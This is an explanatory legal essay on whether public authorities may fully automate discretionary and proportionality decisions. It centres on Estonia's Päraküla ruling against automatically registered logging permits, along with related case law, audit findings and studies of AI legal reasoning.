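# Whether public authorities can automate decisions that require discretion or proportionality without any human involvement

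## What it means to decide without a person

Public authorities make millions of decisions about people and businesses every day, such as granting building permits, assessing taxes, paying benefits and imposing fines. Computers have long helped officials make these decisions, and in a growing number of fields the computer now issues the decision itself, without an official reading the file first. *A Kratt as an Administrative Body* (Pilving and Mikiver, 2020) gives the example of Estonia's land tax statements, which a program produces entirely from set rules. These statements require no weighing of interests, because the tax is simply the land value multiplied by a tax rate. The legal dispute concerns decisions in which the authority has to weigh interests, choose among outcomes or keep a measure in proportion to its aim. It has reached courts and legislatures over matters as different as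 teaching posts and Estonia's automatically issued logging permits.

Wolswinkel (2022), in *Draft Comparative Study on Administrative Law and the Use of AI*, drew on reports from 24 member states of the Council of Europe, the continent's human rights organisation. He found little administrative legislation on automated decisions and that courts relied on general principles instead. Much of the argument therefore depends on a few legal concepts that predate the software.

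### Bound decisions, discretion and indefinite terms

An administrative act is a binding decision by a public authority in an individual case, such as a permit, a benefit award or a penalty. Under Germany's Fiscal Code (English text in LawEuro's *Second Chapter. Administrative acts*, 2021), the act must also aim at a direct legal effect outside the authority. A note from one official to another is therefore not an administrative act, even if it settles what the authority will later do.

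In a bound decision, the law fixes the outcome once the authority has established the facts. A discretionary decision lets the authority choose whether to act or which outcome to reach, and the usual sign of it in a statute is the word "may". Estonia's *Administrative Procedure Act* (Riigikogu, 2001) defines discretion in nearly these terms. It requires the authority to stay within the limits of its power, use the power for its purpose, take account of the relevant facts and consider legitimate interests.

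An indefinite legal concept is a statutory term, such as "public interest" or "undue hardship", whose meaning somebody must decide in each case. Covilla (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Administrative Discretion*, uses an invented municipal rule to distinguish this from the choice of outcome. A health authority inspects fruit sellers and, if it finds rotten fruit, must close the shop, impose a fine or publicise the matter in the local newspaper. No law defines "rotten", so the inspector has to judge whether the condition for acting is met. Choosing between closure, a fine and publicity is a separate judgement about the consequence. On Covilla's account, German law widely accepts discretion over consequences but confines free judgement about conditions to specific cases. Both judgements pose much the same practical difficulty for anyone writing software, because the statute does not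 contain the answer to either.

### The proportionality test

Proportionality limits what an authority may do even where it plainly has the power to act. The test has three steps.

1. Suitability: the measure must be capable of advancing its aim.
2. Necessity: no milder measure would achieve the aim equally well.
3. Proportionality in the narrow sense: the burden must not be excessive in relation to what the measure achieves.

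A measure that fails at one step is unlawful, and the authority does not need to go on to the next. Suitability and necessity are largely matters of fact and prediction. The last step is harder because it compares things that have no common unit.

The legal philosopher Robert Alexy tried to give the comparison a mathematical form. Pilving and Mikiver apply his formula to a fish factory infected with a dangerous bacterium, which the food authority is thinking of closing:

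$$W_{i,j} = \frac{I_i \cdot W_i \cdot R_i}{I_j \cdot W_j \cdot R_j}$$

Here *i* is consumer health and *j* is the freedom to conduct business. *I* is the intensity of the harm to a principle if the other principle takes priority, *W* with a single index is that principle's general importance, and *R* is the probability that the harm occurs. The authority may close the factory if the result is greater than 1.

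In an invented example, the harm to health counts as 4 and the harm to the business as 2, both principles have the same general importance, and bankruptcy after closure is certain. If the probability of contaminated fish is 0.6, the formula gives (4 × 0.6) / 2 = 1.2 and the factory closes. At a probability of 0.4, the result is 0.8 and it stays open. A computer can do this calculation instantly, but Pilving and Mikiver object that the difficulty lies in setting the inputs. Somebody has to decide that illness counts as 4 and mass unemployment as 2, and the probability may depend on a circumstance that nobody thought of when designing the system.

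### A child benefit and a garden shed

Suppose one statute grants a fixed monthly sum for every child under 16 whom the population register lists as resident in the country. Another says that the authority "may" order an owner to demolish an unlawful building, and a man has built a wooden shed one metre from his neighbour's fence without a permit.

| Step | Child benefit | Demolition of the shed |
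|---|---|---|
| Establish the facts | Date of birth and address, both in the register | Aerial photographs and the permit register reveal the shed and the missing permit, but not its use or its history |
| Apply the legal condition | Under 16 and resident: yes or no | Does a shed of this size count as a "building"? |
| Decide whether to act | No choice | Act, or leave the shed standing |
| Choose the outcome | The statute fixes the sum | Demolition, relocation, alteration or a late permit, and by what date |
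| Test proportionality | Nothing left for the authority to weigh | All three steps |

Deciding on the child benefit never requires a judgement that the statute does not supply, because the legislature made the register entry decisive. If the statute instead required that the child "permanently lives" in the country, that phrase alone could make the decision unfit for automation, because the second step would require judgement in some cases, such as that of a girl who spends her school terms with her father abroad.

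In the shed example, deciding whether the legal condition is met may already require judgement, and from the word "may" onwards judgement is unavoidable. If the aim is to stop fire spreading between buildings, demolition is clearly suitable, but it may not be necessary, because moving the shed three metres or lining one wall with fire-resistant board might work just as well. The last step depends on what the owner stands to lose. He may keep his wheelchair charger in the shed, or a municipal official may have told him ten years ago that he needed no permit. The statute mentions neither circumstance, and a longer one would still leave out others.

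A case is typical for a given system if the system's designers foresaw all its relevant facts, and atypical otherwise. The shed with the old official assurance is atypical for any system with no field for such assurances, even if the shed looks ordinary from the air.

### The software, and the places where people take part

An expert system applies rules that people wrote in advance, for example that the authority must order the demolition of a building that has no permit and stands less than four metres from a boundary. A machine learning system derives its decision rules from data. Its developers might give it thousands of old shed files with their outcomes. Training adjusts numerical weights until the system's outputs match those outcomes as closely as possible, and the authority then applies the resulting model to new files. Pilving and Mikiver stress that this method finds statistical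 correlations, not legal or causal relationships, and that even the model's creators often cannot explain a particular output. Language models are machine learning systems that are trained on very large bodies of text and produce text.

A decision is fully automated if an information system issues it and no official takes part in the individual case before the decision takes effect. People may still be involved at other points, and treating involvement at different points as interchangeable causes much confusion.

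People write an automated system's rules, or choose the training data and the target that a model should predict. In doing so, they make the interpretive choices that officials would otherwise make in individual cases. For example, someone on the project decides once, for everyone, whether a carport is a "building", usually without hearing any of the affected owners.

Prior human involvement means that an official considers the individual case before the decision takes effect. It can cover every case or only some. Palmiotto (2024), in *When Is a Decision Automated?*, explains that under the European Union's regulation on travel authorisations for visa-exempt visitors, the system issues an authorisation automatically if its database checks find nothing, and national officials decide the remaining applications. Norway's immigration directorate similarly automates positive decisions on family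 immigration and citizenship. But an official's presence alone matters little. Under European data protection guidance, as Palmiotto summarises it, the test is whether the person has the authority and competence to change the result and considers all the relevant data. Wolswinkel points to automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's output and examine it less critically than a colleague's. Pilving and Mikiver argue that parliamentary approval is needed just as much when an official merely stamps the output as when no official is involved.

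Officials can also check samples of the decisions, which is a good way to find recurring faults, such as a misread register field. But sampling does not help an owner whose case falls outside the sample, and Pilving and Mikiver doubt that any programme of tests can cover every situation that arises in real life.

Review on request means that an official considers the case only after the decision, and only if someone affected asks. Pilving and Mikiver suggest making the first decision automatically and giving the person a month to apply for one made by an official. *Can everyday AI be ethical* (2018) describes a related guarantee in French law, under which an authority may not decide an administrative appeal solely by automated processing of personal data. Review on request works only if the affected person learns of the decision, understands that something is wrong and acts in time. A wrong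 decision about a benefit usually costs the person money, which the authority can pay later. The authority cannot undo the demolition of a shed, so the owner would need to obtain interim relief before it happens, a court order that suspends the decision until the dispute is settled.

### Three separate questions

Debates about automation often conflate three questions: whether the law permits it, whether a system can do the weighing, and whether a person would do it better. Answering yes to one does not answer the other two.

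Statutes and constitutional principles determine whether an authority may fully automate a discretionary decision, however good the software is. Germany does not allow full automation where there is discretion. Spain's law on automated administrative action does not mention discretion, and Covilla infers that automated discretionary decisions are lawful there. Where no statute addresses the question, general doctrine may apply. Pilving and Mikiver think that an Estonian authority that left a complex discretionary decision entirely to an algorithm would commit a gross error, because it would have failed to exercise its discretion. Wolswinkel reports a similar concern in the literature about "fettering", where an authority binds itself in advance and then no longer considers the individual case.

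Whether machines can exercise discretion is an empirical question, and the evidence has changed. In 2020 Pilving and Mikiver considered machine discretion unrealistic for the near future. They argued that discretionary decisions are too unusual to yield enough training data and that the systems of the day could not follow context. Large language models have weakened the argument about context. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) challenges the traditional view that AI systems cannot identify new but intuitively relevant features of a case. However, *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) reports that models failed badly at a Polish qualifying exam for adjudicators of procurement appeals, averaging 72% for factual correctness and staying below 40% for legal reasoning.

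Newer models do much better on a different test. *JusticeAxis* (2026) measures whether a model's legal judgment falls between rigid rule application and discretion without grounds. GPT-5.6 achieved this in about 94% of cases and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 91%, while Gemma 4 31B, a much smaller model, managed 34%. Gemma mostly erred by exercising ungrounded discretion. Claude Sonnet 5 was more often too rigid (12% of answers) than ungrounded (4%), and rigidity is the more worrying fault in an atypical case. These are strong results, but the benchmark supplies the facts, whereas Estonian law requires an authority to establish them, if necessary by collecting evidence on its own initiative. Being good at weighing facts will not help a model discover an assurance that someone gave over a garden fence ten years ago.

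Comparing automated decisions with human ones requires evidence about how people decide. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) studies whether judges already follow something like rules, which it expressly distinguishes from whether simple rules would outperform them. The legal scholar Eric Posner has run experiments on whether human and AI judges stick to legal rules or let fairness and sympathy count, as University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* recounts. In a passage that the American bankruptcy judge Cynthia Norton quoted in 2025, Posner and his co-author Saran regard people's readiness to depart from a rule as a strength when following it would produce a bad outcome. They had tested GPT-4o, which is now an old model. They also observed that human judges vary in philosophy and strategy. If case officers vary in the same way, two neighbours with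 identical sheds could receive different decisions.

Even if automated systems clearly outperformed officials, a disagreement of principle would remain. Pilving and Mikiver respond to a claim by the American scholars Coglianese and Lehr that, in some situations, machine learning without a hearing could be more accurate on average than officials who hold one. They argue that a citizen who falls within the margin of error still has a right to a lawful decision in his or her own case. Coglianese and Lehr's point is persuasive where hearings rarely change the outcome, but much less so where the outcome depends on facts that only the affected person knows.

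### Reasons for and against requiring a person

The oldest reason for requiring a person to decide is to do justice in the individual case. Authorities have always used internal guidelines to keep their discretion consistent, but Pilving and Mikiver note that officials must keep both the right and the duty to depart from them in atypical cases. An expert system applies its rules even in those cases unless somebody designs it to allow exceptions.

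The right to be heard serves the same end, because unforeseen facts often come to light in a hearing. Pilving and Mikiver give the example of a man whose years of regular exercise predict that he will train this week, but who has just broken his leg. They also connect the hearing with dignity, and on that view it matters even when it does not change the decision.

According to *Specification languages for computational laws versus basic legal principles* (2025), the duty to give reasons lets the affected person understand a decision and contest it. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (2021) describes a body of administrative law that has no general duty to give reasons, although failing to give them can sometimes be unlawful. Covilla observes that an official's stated reasons may differ from the real ones. Still, an official can at least answer questions about them. Pilving and Mikiver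 recall that Houston used an algorithmic process in 2011 to end teachers' contracts, and that the school administrator could not explain in court how it worked because he neither owned nor controlled the technology.

That episode also raises the question of accountability. The decision always formally belongs to the authority that uses the system, but the authority may not control its content, particularly if a private company built the software. In Germany the concern is also constitutional. The country's answers to ACA-Europe, an association of supreme administrative courts, cite a provision of the Basic Law that, as a rule, reserves the exercise of sovereign authority for members of the public service bound by a duty of loyalty.

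Automation, on the other hand, is faster and cheaper. A program can answer in seconds, at night, and in any number of cases, and an official who no longer has to handle child benefits has more time for the sheds. The program also makes fewer human mistakes, such as forgetting a deadline or miscopying a figure. But its own errors recur across a very large number of decisions, so a fault that affects one case in a thousand will affect a thousand people if the program decides a million cases.

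Equal treatment is probably the most attractive argument for automation in principle. Wolswinkel notes a growing acceptance in administrative law that consistently applied policy rules, with exceptions for unusual cases, make decisions more predictable. An expert system provides equal treatment in a strict sense, since the same entries always produce the same result, but it also treats different cases alike if it has no field for the difference between them. Language models may not provide equal treatment even in this strict sense. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) took complaints to the American consumer finance regulator and had two models rewrite them in 36 styles, varying the writer's apparent age, region, education and social standing while instructing the models to preserve the facts. Rewriting the complaints into a standard style did not make individual decisions more stable. Averaging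 the results over three styles reduced the instability of the underlying scores by about a fifth, but reduced disagreement over whether the complainant should receive money by less than one percentage point.

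## Estonia's automatically issued logging permits

An Estonian landowner who wants to fell trees sends a forest notification to the Environmental Board, a state agency, stating the place and type of felling planned. Once the Board registers the notification, the notification serves as a logging permit. In May 2021 the Board's software registered a group of notifications for forest at Päraküla, a village in Pärnu County, without an official considering them first. A local association, Päraküla selts, went to court. On 28 September 2023 the Supreme Court of Estonia declared the permits unlawful (case no. 3-21-979).

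The Supreme Court's judgment probably concerned ten permits, though accounts of the case differ. According to the Climate Litigation Database's *Päraküla selts MTÜ vs. Environmental Board*, the Board registered ten notifications covering 8.5 hectares, including clear-cutting on 4.4 hectares, and the association filed two complaints, which the Court later joined. According to ERR News' *Estonia's top court*, the dispute concerned four permits for clear-cutting on two properties. Both can be right if four of the ten notifications allowed clear-cutting and the other six allowed milder felling, which would fit with clear-cutting covering only about half of the area. RASK, the law firm that represents the association, gives a figure of more than ten notifications, but that includes several court disputes.

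The association argued that the forest was the habitat of 20 endangered bird species. It also objected that the Board had given no reasons, so nobody could tell whether it had considered biodiversity. For RASK, the case raised the wider question of whether an authority legitimately uses its discretion when it registers notifications as "decisions made by an automated system". Tallinn Administrative Court dismissed the complaints in November and December 2021, and the Circuit Court did the same on similar grounds. The Supreme Court overruled both and ordered the Board to pay €19,000 in procedural costs.

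### How the Board's software worked

Pilving's *Requirements for electronic procedures in the recent case law* describes the Board's program as an expert system. The Board issued tens of thousands of permits a year, and the program could issue one within seconds. Software of this kind compares the entries in a notification, such as the plot and the type of felling, with public register data on the same land. If it finds nothing it was programmed to look for, it registers the notification.

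Notifications of felling that would affect protected natural assets go to a specialist, according to Estonia's National Audit Office (Riigikontroll, 2025). The specialist decides using the rules and management plan of the protected area, the action plan for the species and official guidance on managing forests where protected species live. In Natura areas, which belong to the European Union's network of conservation sites, the specialist either makes a discretionary decision or carries out a preliminary assessment of the felling's effects. The specialist starts from the Estonian nature information system (EELIS) and arranges fieldwork if its data are old or incomplete.

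Riigikontroll described this arrangement four years after the Päraküla permits, but it shows a weakness in dividing the work this way. A specialist who notices that the data look old can send somebody into the forest, but only in cases that reach a specialist. If a nest is not in any register, the notification may be processed automatically without a specialist ever seeing it.

At Päraküla the problem was simpler. The county's spatial plan recorded the decisive fact, that the land belonged to a green network, but nobody had programmed the system to consider what the network required.

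### A duty without instructions

A green network is a planning tool for keeping habitats connected, made up of core areas and the corridors that join them. Estonia's Planning Act defines it as a system of natural and semi-natural communities that preserves different types of ecosystem and landscape and balances the effects of settlement and economic activity. The Päraküla forest lay in a core area. The law does not prohibit felling as such even in core areas, and the Supreme Court confirmed in a later case that a forest's place in the network does not in itself rule out clear-cutting.

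The Board's discretion comes from several rules taken together. *Raielubade andmise vaidlused kohtupraktikas 2024. aastal* (Vaarmari and Palts, 2024), a review commissioned by a forest protection association, traces them through the case law on logging disputes. The Forest Act lets the Board refuse a notification if the planned felling does not meet legal requirements. The courts count the municipality's general plan and a general statutory duty to avoid environmental danger among these requirements. People must tolerate such a danger only exceptionally, where an overriding interest makes the activity necessary, no reasonable alternative exists and the necessary steps have been taken to reduce the danger. "Environmental danger" and "overriding interest" are indefinite legal concepts, and no register records either one.

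A municipality can make the Board's task much easier by writing precise conditions into its plan. If a plan said that no clear-cut in a core area may exceed one hectare, a program could apply the rule correctly every time by comparing two numbers. The municipality responsible for Päraküla had set no specific conditions for protecting the network, which, Pilving explains, gave the Board broad discretion. The Board still had a legal duty to protect the network and had to work out what that duty meant for each felling, though a programmer could easily read a plan without conditions as leaving nothing to check. According to Riigikohus' *Riigikohtu praktika ülevaade* (2023), the Supreme Court's digest of its judgments, the Board may not ignore the protection of habitats in a particular part of the network on the grounds that the general plan has paid too little attention to it.

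The Board also has to consider each felling together with other effects on the network, which is difficult for a program that handles notifications one at a time. If forty owners in a core area of 200 hectares each plan a two-hectare clear-cut, each felling removes 1% of the forest and looks harmless, but together they remove 40%. The software could easily keep a running total, but somebody would still have to decide at what total the network stops working, and whether to refuse the twentieth owner what the first nineteen received.

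Besides registering or refusing, the Board can add conditions to a permit. Vaarmari and Palts report that, under the Päraküla judgment, it may do so where it sees a concrete risk that felling would break the statutory bans on disturbing birds, but it need not copy those bans into every permit. Tallinn Administrative Court relied on this in June 2024, when it upheld seasonal limits on a clear-cut in the habitat of the lesser spotted eagle. The Board's discretion therefore covers both whether the legal condition is met and what to do about it, the same two kinds of judgement that the health inspector faced in Covilla's example of the rotten fruit.

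Municipalities may eventually take over some of this work. In December 2024, the Supreme Court ordered the council of Kose, a rural municipality, to decide again on felling limits in its general plan that would keep the green network functioning (Riigikohus, 2024). If councils adopt measurable limits, the software will be able to apply them, and more permits will become bound decisions, or nearly so. Until then, the Board must follow Päraküla.

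### What the court required of the Board

The court started from the premise that an automated decision is an administrative act like any other, so the general principles of administrative procedure apply to it in full. The Board therefore had to meet the same standard for permits that a computer issues as for those that an official issues.

The court held that an authority that uses an information system is responsible for the lawfulness of the system's automated decisions. The authority must ensure that the underlying data are correct, complete and up to date, and that the system complies with all applicable legal rules. Completeness is the most demanding requirement, because a register can lack the relevant fact even if every entry in it is true. Under the ruling, an Estonian authority also cannot use the Houston school administrator's excuse that somebody else controlled the technology.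 It is responsible for the result even if it cannot find out how its software treats green networks.

In another case that Pilving describes, the court was more lenient towards rigid software. Mr Tammer tried to renew his weapons permit through the police's online portal, which would not accept his application without a psychiatrist's certificate that long waiting times had kept him from getting. The Supreme Court excused his late application because the Administrative Procedure Act requires authorities to accept incomplete applications and set a deadline for completing them. The majority did not consider the portal's structure unlawful, but a dissenting opinion held that such portals should accept incomplete applications and help people correct them. The difference from Päraküla is probably that the portal only blocked an application, which the court could remedy for Tammer by excusing his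 delay, while the Board's software granted permits without a step that the law required.

That step was to check whether the felling, together with other effects, would compromise the network's preservation, functioning, integrity or cohesion. The system did not check this in the individual case, so the permits were unlawful, and the association did not have to find a bug in the code to show this.

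The Tallinn Circuit Court applied the same reasoning in February 2024 to permits at Palojärve. The lower court had dismissed that complaint in 2022, partly because the plans contained no specific ban on felling. The Circuit Court found that the plans only declared the network's importance, without assessing the effects of forestry or limiting felling. It held that the Board could not register the notifications without establishing and weighing the circumstances, and found the decisions unlawful on that ground without examining the other arguments.

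According to ERR News, the court held that a human being must take part in the decision if the available technology cannot meet the legal requirements. The authority may not weaken those requirements to suit its program. On this reasoning, a person is needed because the software cannot do a specific task, so the need can change when the software does. If an improved program could properly assess a felling's effect on a core area, an official would not be needed for that purpose.

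The ruling also affects what a permit must contain. The court faulted the Board for failing to inform the public before registering the notifications. If the Board rejects weighty objections, it must explain why. In June 2024, in a dispute between a landowner's neighbour and the Board, the court added that administrative cost does not excuse a lack of reasons, because giving reasons for any decision uses some resources. This weakens a practical argument for automation. A program can add a standard paragraph to every permit at no cost, but that paragraph cannot address an unforeseen objection.

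### Which discretionary decisions a program may take

According to Pilving's summary of the judgment, the Supreme Court allows authorities to automate standard discretionary decisions but requires a human official to decide complex or atypical cases.

A program with fixed rules can take a discretionary decision because officials can do the weighing in advance for a whole class of cases. The Board might study a core area and conclude that light thinning does not threaten it, as long as recent felling stays below a certain share of the forest and no protected bird nests nearby. The program would then register every notification that meets these conditions and send the rest to an official. One could object that this is "fettering", and in effect turns discretion into a bound decision. The objection is weaker if unusual cases reach an official who is free to depart from the rule, and much stronger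 if the program registers them automatically.

Later judgments give some idea of which fellings might count as standard. In November 2024 Tallinn Circuit Court rejected an environmental association's complaint about felling in a green network, holding that small-scale sanitary felling, which removes diseased or damaged trees, could not amount to an environmental danger. If other courts agree, the Board could reasonably write a rule for such felling.

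The Supreme Court's June 2024 judgment also narrowed what the Board must investigate. The neighbour feared that felling would remove a buffer against noise and dust from a planned mine. The court held that the network's primary function is to protect biodiversity, unless the municipality's plan provides otherwise. The Board therefore does not have to examine on its own initiative how each felling would affect noise between properties. A neighbour whose land adjoins the felling site has to show that the felling would cause an environmental danger there. Designers of an automated system can therefore leave noise out of the routine check and involve an official when a neighbour substantiates an objection.

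A dispute over the white-tailed eagle shows how software could easily decide a case wrongly. The Board refused to allow felling on land that EELIS recorded in its entirety as the eagle's habitat. New protection rules were being prepared but had not been adopted, so they did not yet restrict felling. Tallinn Administrative Court upheld the refusal because part of the habitat would otherwise have disappeared before the rules were in place, and the duty to avoid environmental danger was a sufficient ground. A program that checked only for restrictions in force would have registered the notification. Its designers could add draft rules to the checks, and the next case of this kind would then be typical, but the court's distinction works only if the system can recognise a case that its designers did not foresee.

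### The climate argument and the refusal of a general halt

The association also argued that forests absorb carbon and help the country adapt to climate change, and that the Board had not assessed the climate impact of the felling at all. The court agreed that climate mitigation and adaptation are among the main purposes of a green network, but it did not require the Board to assess the climate impact of a single notification. According to the Climate Litigation Database's summary, the court reasoned that one felling obviously cannot prevent Estonia from meeting its climate targets, and that general climate targets do not create a moratorium on felling. It also found that there are no guidelines in force for estimating the cumulative effect of many fellings, and no principles for dividing a climate "quota" among applicants.

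This is a little hard to reconcile with the rest of the judgment. The Board had to exercise judgement on habitats even though the municipality had given it no specific conditions, yet the court treated the lack of guidelines on climate as a reason for the Board not to assess climate effects. The best defence of the distinction is that habitat damage is local. An ecologist can tell from a map of one core area what losing a particular stand would do to it, whereas the carbon in that stand matters only as part of a national total, and choosing which owners may use up that total is a political decision about distribution. This defence is less convincing for my invented example of forty clear-cuts, because there too each felling is harmless alone and somebody has to decide which owner may not log.

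As a result, the Board's software does not need to run a climate check for each permit. If the court had required one, automatic registration would have been very difficult for any forest in Estonia, inside or outside a green network.

The court also declined to stop the registration of notifications throughout the green network, although it acknowledged that the Board's current practice departed from its ruling. According to ERR News, a general suspension would restrict people's freedoms disproportionately, because protecting the network does not require a full ban on felling, or even on clear-cutting. Proportionality here protected the landowners, many of whom presumably wanted to do things that a proper assessment would have allowed. A halt would have blocked them because of a fault in the Board's software.

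### Whether the software needs its own statute

According to the digest, the permits were unlawful because there was no assessment of the green network and no public notice. The digest does not cite the lack of a statute authorising automation as a ground. The Board's program was an expert system, whose rules an official can read, correct and take responsibility for before the program applies them to anyone. The case for a separate statutory basis is strongest for machine learning systems, because the authority may not know in advance what rule it is applying.

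Pilving and Mikiver addressed this question three years before the judgment. They start from the constitutional rule that public authorities may exercise power only on the basis of law, and argue that the need for a specific statutory provision depends on what the system does. If it only helps to prepare a decision, for example by forecasting emissions before an official decides on an environmental permit, they see no need for one, because the authority may organise its own procedure. The question of Parliament's approval arises only when the official's role becomes a formality or disappears. In their view, learning systems are inherently unpredictable and may depart from the law as they learn.

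By then parliament had authorised automated decisions in three fields: taxation, environmental charges and unemployment insurance. The Taxation Act places no limit on the type of decision that can be automated, although its explanatory report shows that the drafters did not think automation was possible where the authority has discretion. Pilving and Mikiver accept a broad power in taxation, where legal definitions are rather precise. They warn that a general power to automate any administrative act could violate the Constitution, because each field raises its own problems and needs its own safeguards. They also warn that an expensive system that is hard to change may start to obstruct new legislation and lead parliament to adapt the law to the software.

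### The 2020 argument and the judgment compared

Pilving and Mikiver presented the article as their personal opinion. At the time, Pilving chaired the Supreme Court's Administrative Law Chamber, which later decided Päraküla, and Mikiver was an adviser at the Ministry of Justice. Much of the judgment's reasoning follows the article, but the judgment is more permissive towards expert systems and places less weight on the type of technology.

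The article distinguishes legal rules that give step-by-step instructions from those that only set a goal. Instructions translate into code fairly well, but goals such as a better living environment or economical land use do not, because the statute doesn't specify how much of one to give up for another. The duty to keep a green network functioning is a goal of this kind. Pilving and Mikiver concluded that an algorithm whose rules are all written by people is unsuited to discretionary decisions, since circumstances are unpredictable. Taken literally, that conclusion would have ruled out the Board's expert system for every permit that involves discretion. The court's position is milder and allows standard discretionary decisions to be automated.

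The article's own conclusion is milder too. It allows full automation of decisions that are fairly routine but not quite mechanical, if the decision benefits its recipient, has no negative side effects for the public, and the algorithm can interpret the facts. The person affected must also be able to ask for a human decision. For moderately complex decisions, an official should examine the parties' arguments, check that the facts are complete and prepare the reasons before approving the result. People should do most of the work on the most complex decisions, although software may help with parts of them.

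A logging permit in a core area meets the first condition because the owner gets what he asked for, but it fails the second if the felling damages a habitat that the public has an interest in. Under the article's test, an official would then have to decide on the permit, or at least approve it, whereas the court's test allows automatic registration if the system can make the necessary assessment. The article's safeguard of human review on request would also do little here if only the owner could request it. An owner whose notification goes through in seconds has no reason to ask for a review, and people concerned about the birds would be unable to.

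This case also complicates Pilving and Mikiver's argument that discretionary decisions yield too little training data. The Board issues tens of thousands of logging permits a year, so it has plenty of past decisions, but a model trained on those the old system issued in green networks would learn from thousands of examples that the network makes no difference. It would repeat the fault that the Supreme Court condemned, without a readable rule that anyone could correct. The Board would first need a large set of properly reasoned decisions, which only people could have supplied at the time.

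Pilving and Mikiver's doubts about whether software can gather the relevant facts hold up better today than their doubts about whether it can follow context. They point out that a machine can consider only what somebody has digitised or sensors can read, while an official can ask a neighbour or visit the site. A much better language model would help the Board read a vague general plan, and perhaps weigh it sensibly, but it would not find an eagle's nest that is missing from EELIS. Pilving and Mikiver do see a good use for machine learning in modelling protected populations and long-term environmental effects, where officials also lack certain knowledge. A model might predict how far a clear-cut would isolate two parts of a core area from each other, and an official would then decide whether that is acceptable.

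The article's view of judicial review closely matches the judgment. Pilving and Mikiver argue that courts should not have to examine source code and training data, because this would make judges, rather than the authority, responsible for ensuring that the algorithm is lawful. They propose an "administrative Turing test", named after Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a human in conversation. Under their test, people should not be able to tell from a decision whether the authority used artificial intelligence to make it. Technical explanations of the program's output are not enough. For example, software might be able to show that it would have stopped a notification if the plot had been in a nature reserve. This would tell the Päraküla association what the program checks for, but not why the Board considered it acceptable to clear-cut a core area of the green network, a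 question the Board had not considered in 2021.

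## Environmental harm that comes before a challenge

Review on request fails when the Environmental Board's software wrongly registers a forest notification. The landowner is the only person certain to hear of the decision, and he is satisfied because he has the permit he asked for. The neighbours may not know that a decision was made. By contrast, someone who loses a benefit through a computer's mistake notices when the money does not arrive.

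This also distorts what an authority learns about its own software. Suppose the program wrongly refuses 50 notifications and wrongly registers another 50. The Board will probably hear about most of the refusals, because the owners have a reason to object, but about few of the registrations. If it corrects only the faults that complaints reveal, the program will wrongly refuse fewer notifications but will keep registering ones it should refuse. Data protection law also gives the neighbours little protection, because a decision about somebody else's trees is not normally about their personal data.

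Riigikontroll (2025), the National Audit Office, lists mistakes of this kind. An observer recorded a habitat of lady's slipper orchids in the Nabala-Tuhala area on 30 June 2018, but the record entered the register only on 13 August 2019, and loggers had clear-cut the site that spring. On the island of Saaremaa, the Board's system failed to identify protected yews on the land and issued an automatic permit. Review on request might have saved the yews if somebody had known to ask for it. It would probably not have saved the orchids, because an official checking the register in early 2019 would not have found the habitat there either.

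### From the notification to the felling

The Board has 15 working days to check a notification, according to a 2024 letter it received from Estonia's Chancellor of Justice (*Metsateatise menetlemise aeg lähtudes seadustest*). Under the version of the Forest Act in force since April 2026 (Riigi Teataja), the owner may then fell trees for 24 months, starting ten days after registration. Anyone who wants a court to annul the permit has 30 days from being notified of it (European e-Justice Portal, *Access to justice at Member State level*).

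These periods do not fit together well. A register extract from the Environmental Board (Keskkonnaamet, 2025) gives the filing, registration and expiry dates for a small clear-cut in Rakvere municipality. The other two dates in the table follow from the general rules.

| Step | Date | What a challenge could still achieve |
|---|---|---|
| The owner files the notification | 19 September 2025 | An objection could change the decision |
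| The Board registers it | 1 October 2025 | A court could suspend the permit before any felling |
| The owner may start felling | about 12 October 2025 | A court could save whatever is still standing |
| The 30 days end for a person notified on the day of registration | 31 October 2025 | Possibly nothing in the forest itself |
| The permit expires | 30 September 2027 | A court could still declare the permit unlawful |

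For almost three weeks in October, a complaint would still meet the legal deadline, but the trees might already have been felled. A harvester can clear a stand of this size (0.41 hectares) in a day or two, and no later court ruling can undo the harm.

A neighbour may not learn of the plan until the felling has begun. The Forest Act requires an owner who clear-cuts a forest to display information about who is doing the work, but only while the work is under way. Someone who learns of the felling from that sign has to find a lawyer and obtain a court order while the trees are being cut. Asking the Board to reconsider is usually too slow as well. The Board generally reviews its own decisions, and it has ten days to answer a challenge and may extend that period by up to 30 days.

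Replanting is compulsory, but the felling ages in the Act suggest how slow recovery is. The minister may set the minimum age for clear-cutting pine at between 90 and 160 years, depending on growing conditions. A pine stand felled by mistake in 2026 would therefore be old enough to fell again in 2116 at the earliest, and even then it may still be unsuitable for some species.

Riigikontroll's *Auditi „Loodusväärtuste kaitse ja raied kaitstavates metsades“ järeltegevused* (2025) gives a rare figure for such a loss. The planned Rail Baltic railway will destroy habitat of the capercaillie, a large forest grouse, and the authorities had chosen other forests to replace it. In January 2024 the state forest manager, RMK, applied to fell in those replacement forests, and the Board approved the permits. RMK felled on 62 hectares before the work stopped, including 17 hectares of the most suitable forest.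 Nothing equivalent was left nearby, so the state had to protect another 443 hectares, 26 times the area of the most suitable forest lost. The county plan that the railway needed was also delayed by about seven months.

Litigation takes much longer than logging. The European e-Justice Portal says that a first-instance environmental case in Estonia can take anything from a few months to several years. The Päraküla dispute took 28 months from registration to the final judgment. Vaarmari and Palts report that if a permit expires in the meantime, the courts let the association ask for a declaration of unlawfulness instead of annulment. Such a declaration is useful for protecting other forests, and Päraküla has changed how courts treat later permits, but a declaration cannot restore a forest that has already been cut down.

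A late challenge can still work when the applicant is slow to use the permit. In Riigikohus' *Teavitamata jäetud naaber võib kaevandamislube vaidlustada isegi aastaid hiljem* (2021), a farmer living beside a peat bog contested mining permits from 2004 and 2012. Nobody had told the farmer about the permits, and locals noticed only in early 2020, when the company began preparing the site. The Supreme Court ordered the lower court to hear the complaint. The peat was still in the ground, so a judgment could still protect the farm. A forest owner who waited as long as the mining company did would lose the permit after two years.

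### Notice before registration

In Päraküla, the Supreme Court moved the challenge to an earlier point. The Board has to inform the public before it registers a notification, and ERR News reports that a week or ten days would be a suitable period for objections. The court considered it enough for the information system to show that somebody has submitted a notification, along with the location and conditions of the felling. It did not require letters or newspaper notices.

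As Vaarmari and Palts read the judgment, the duty applies at least where the felling poses an environmental danger. Taken literally, this is circular for an automated system, which would have to recognise the danger before asking the people who might know about it. The system would have missed the danger to the orchids at Nabala-Tuhala, because nothing in the register suggested one. Publishing every notification avoids the problem and takes the Board little work, because the owner has already entered the data.

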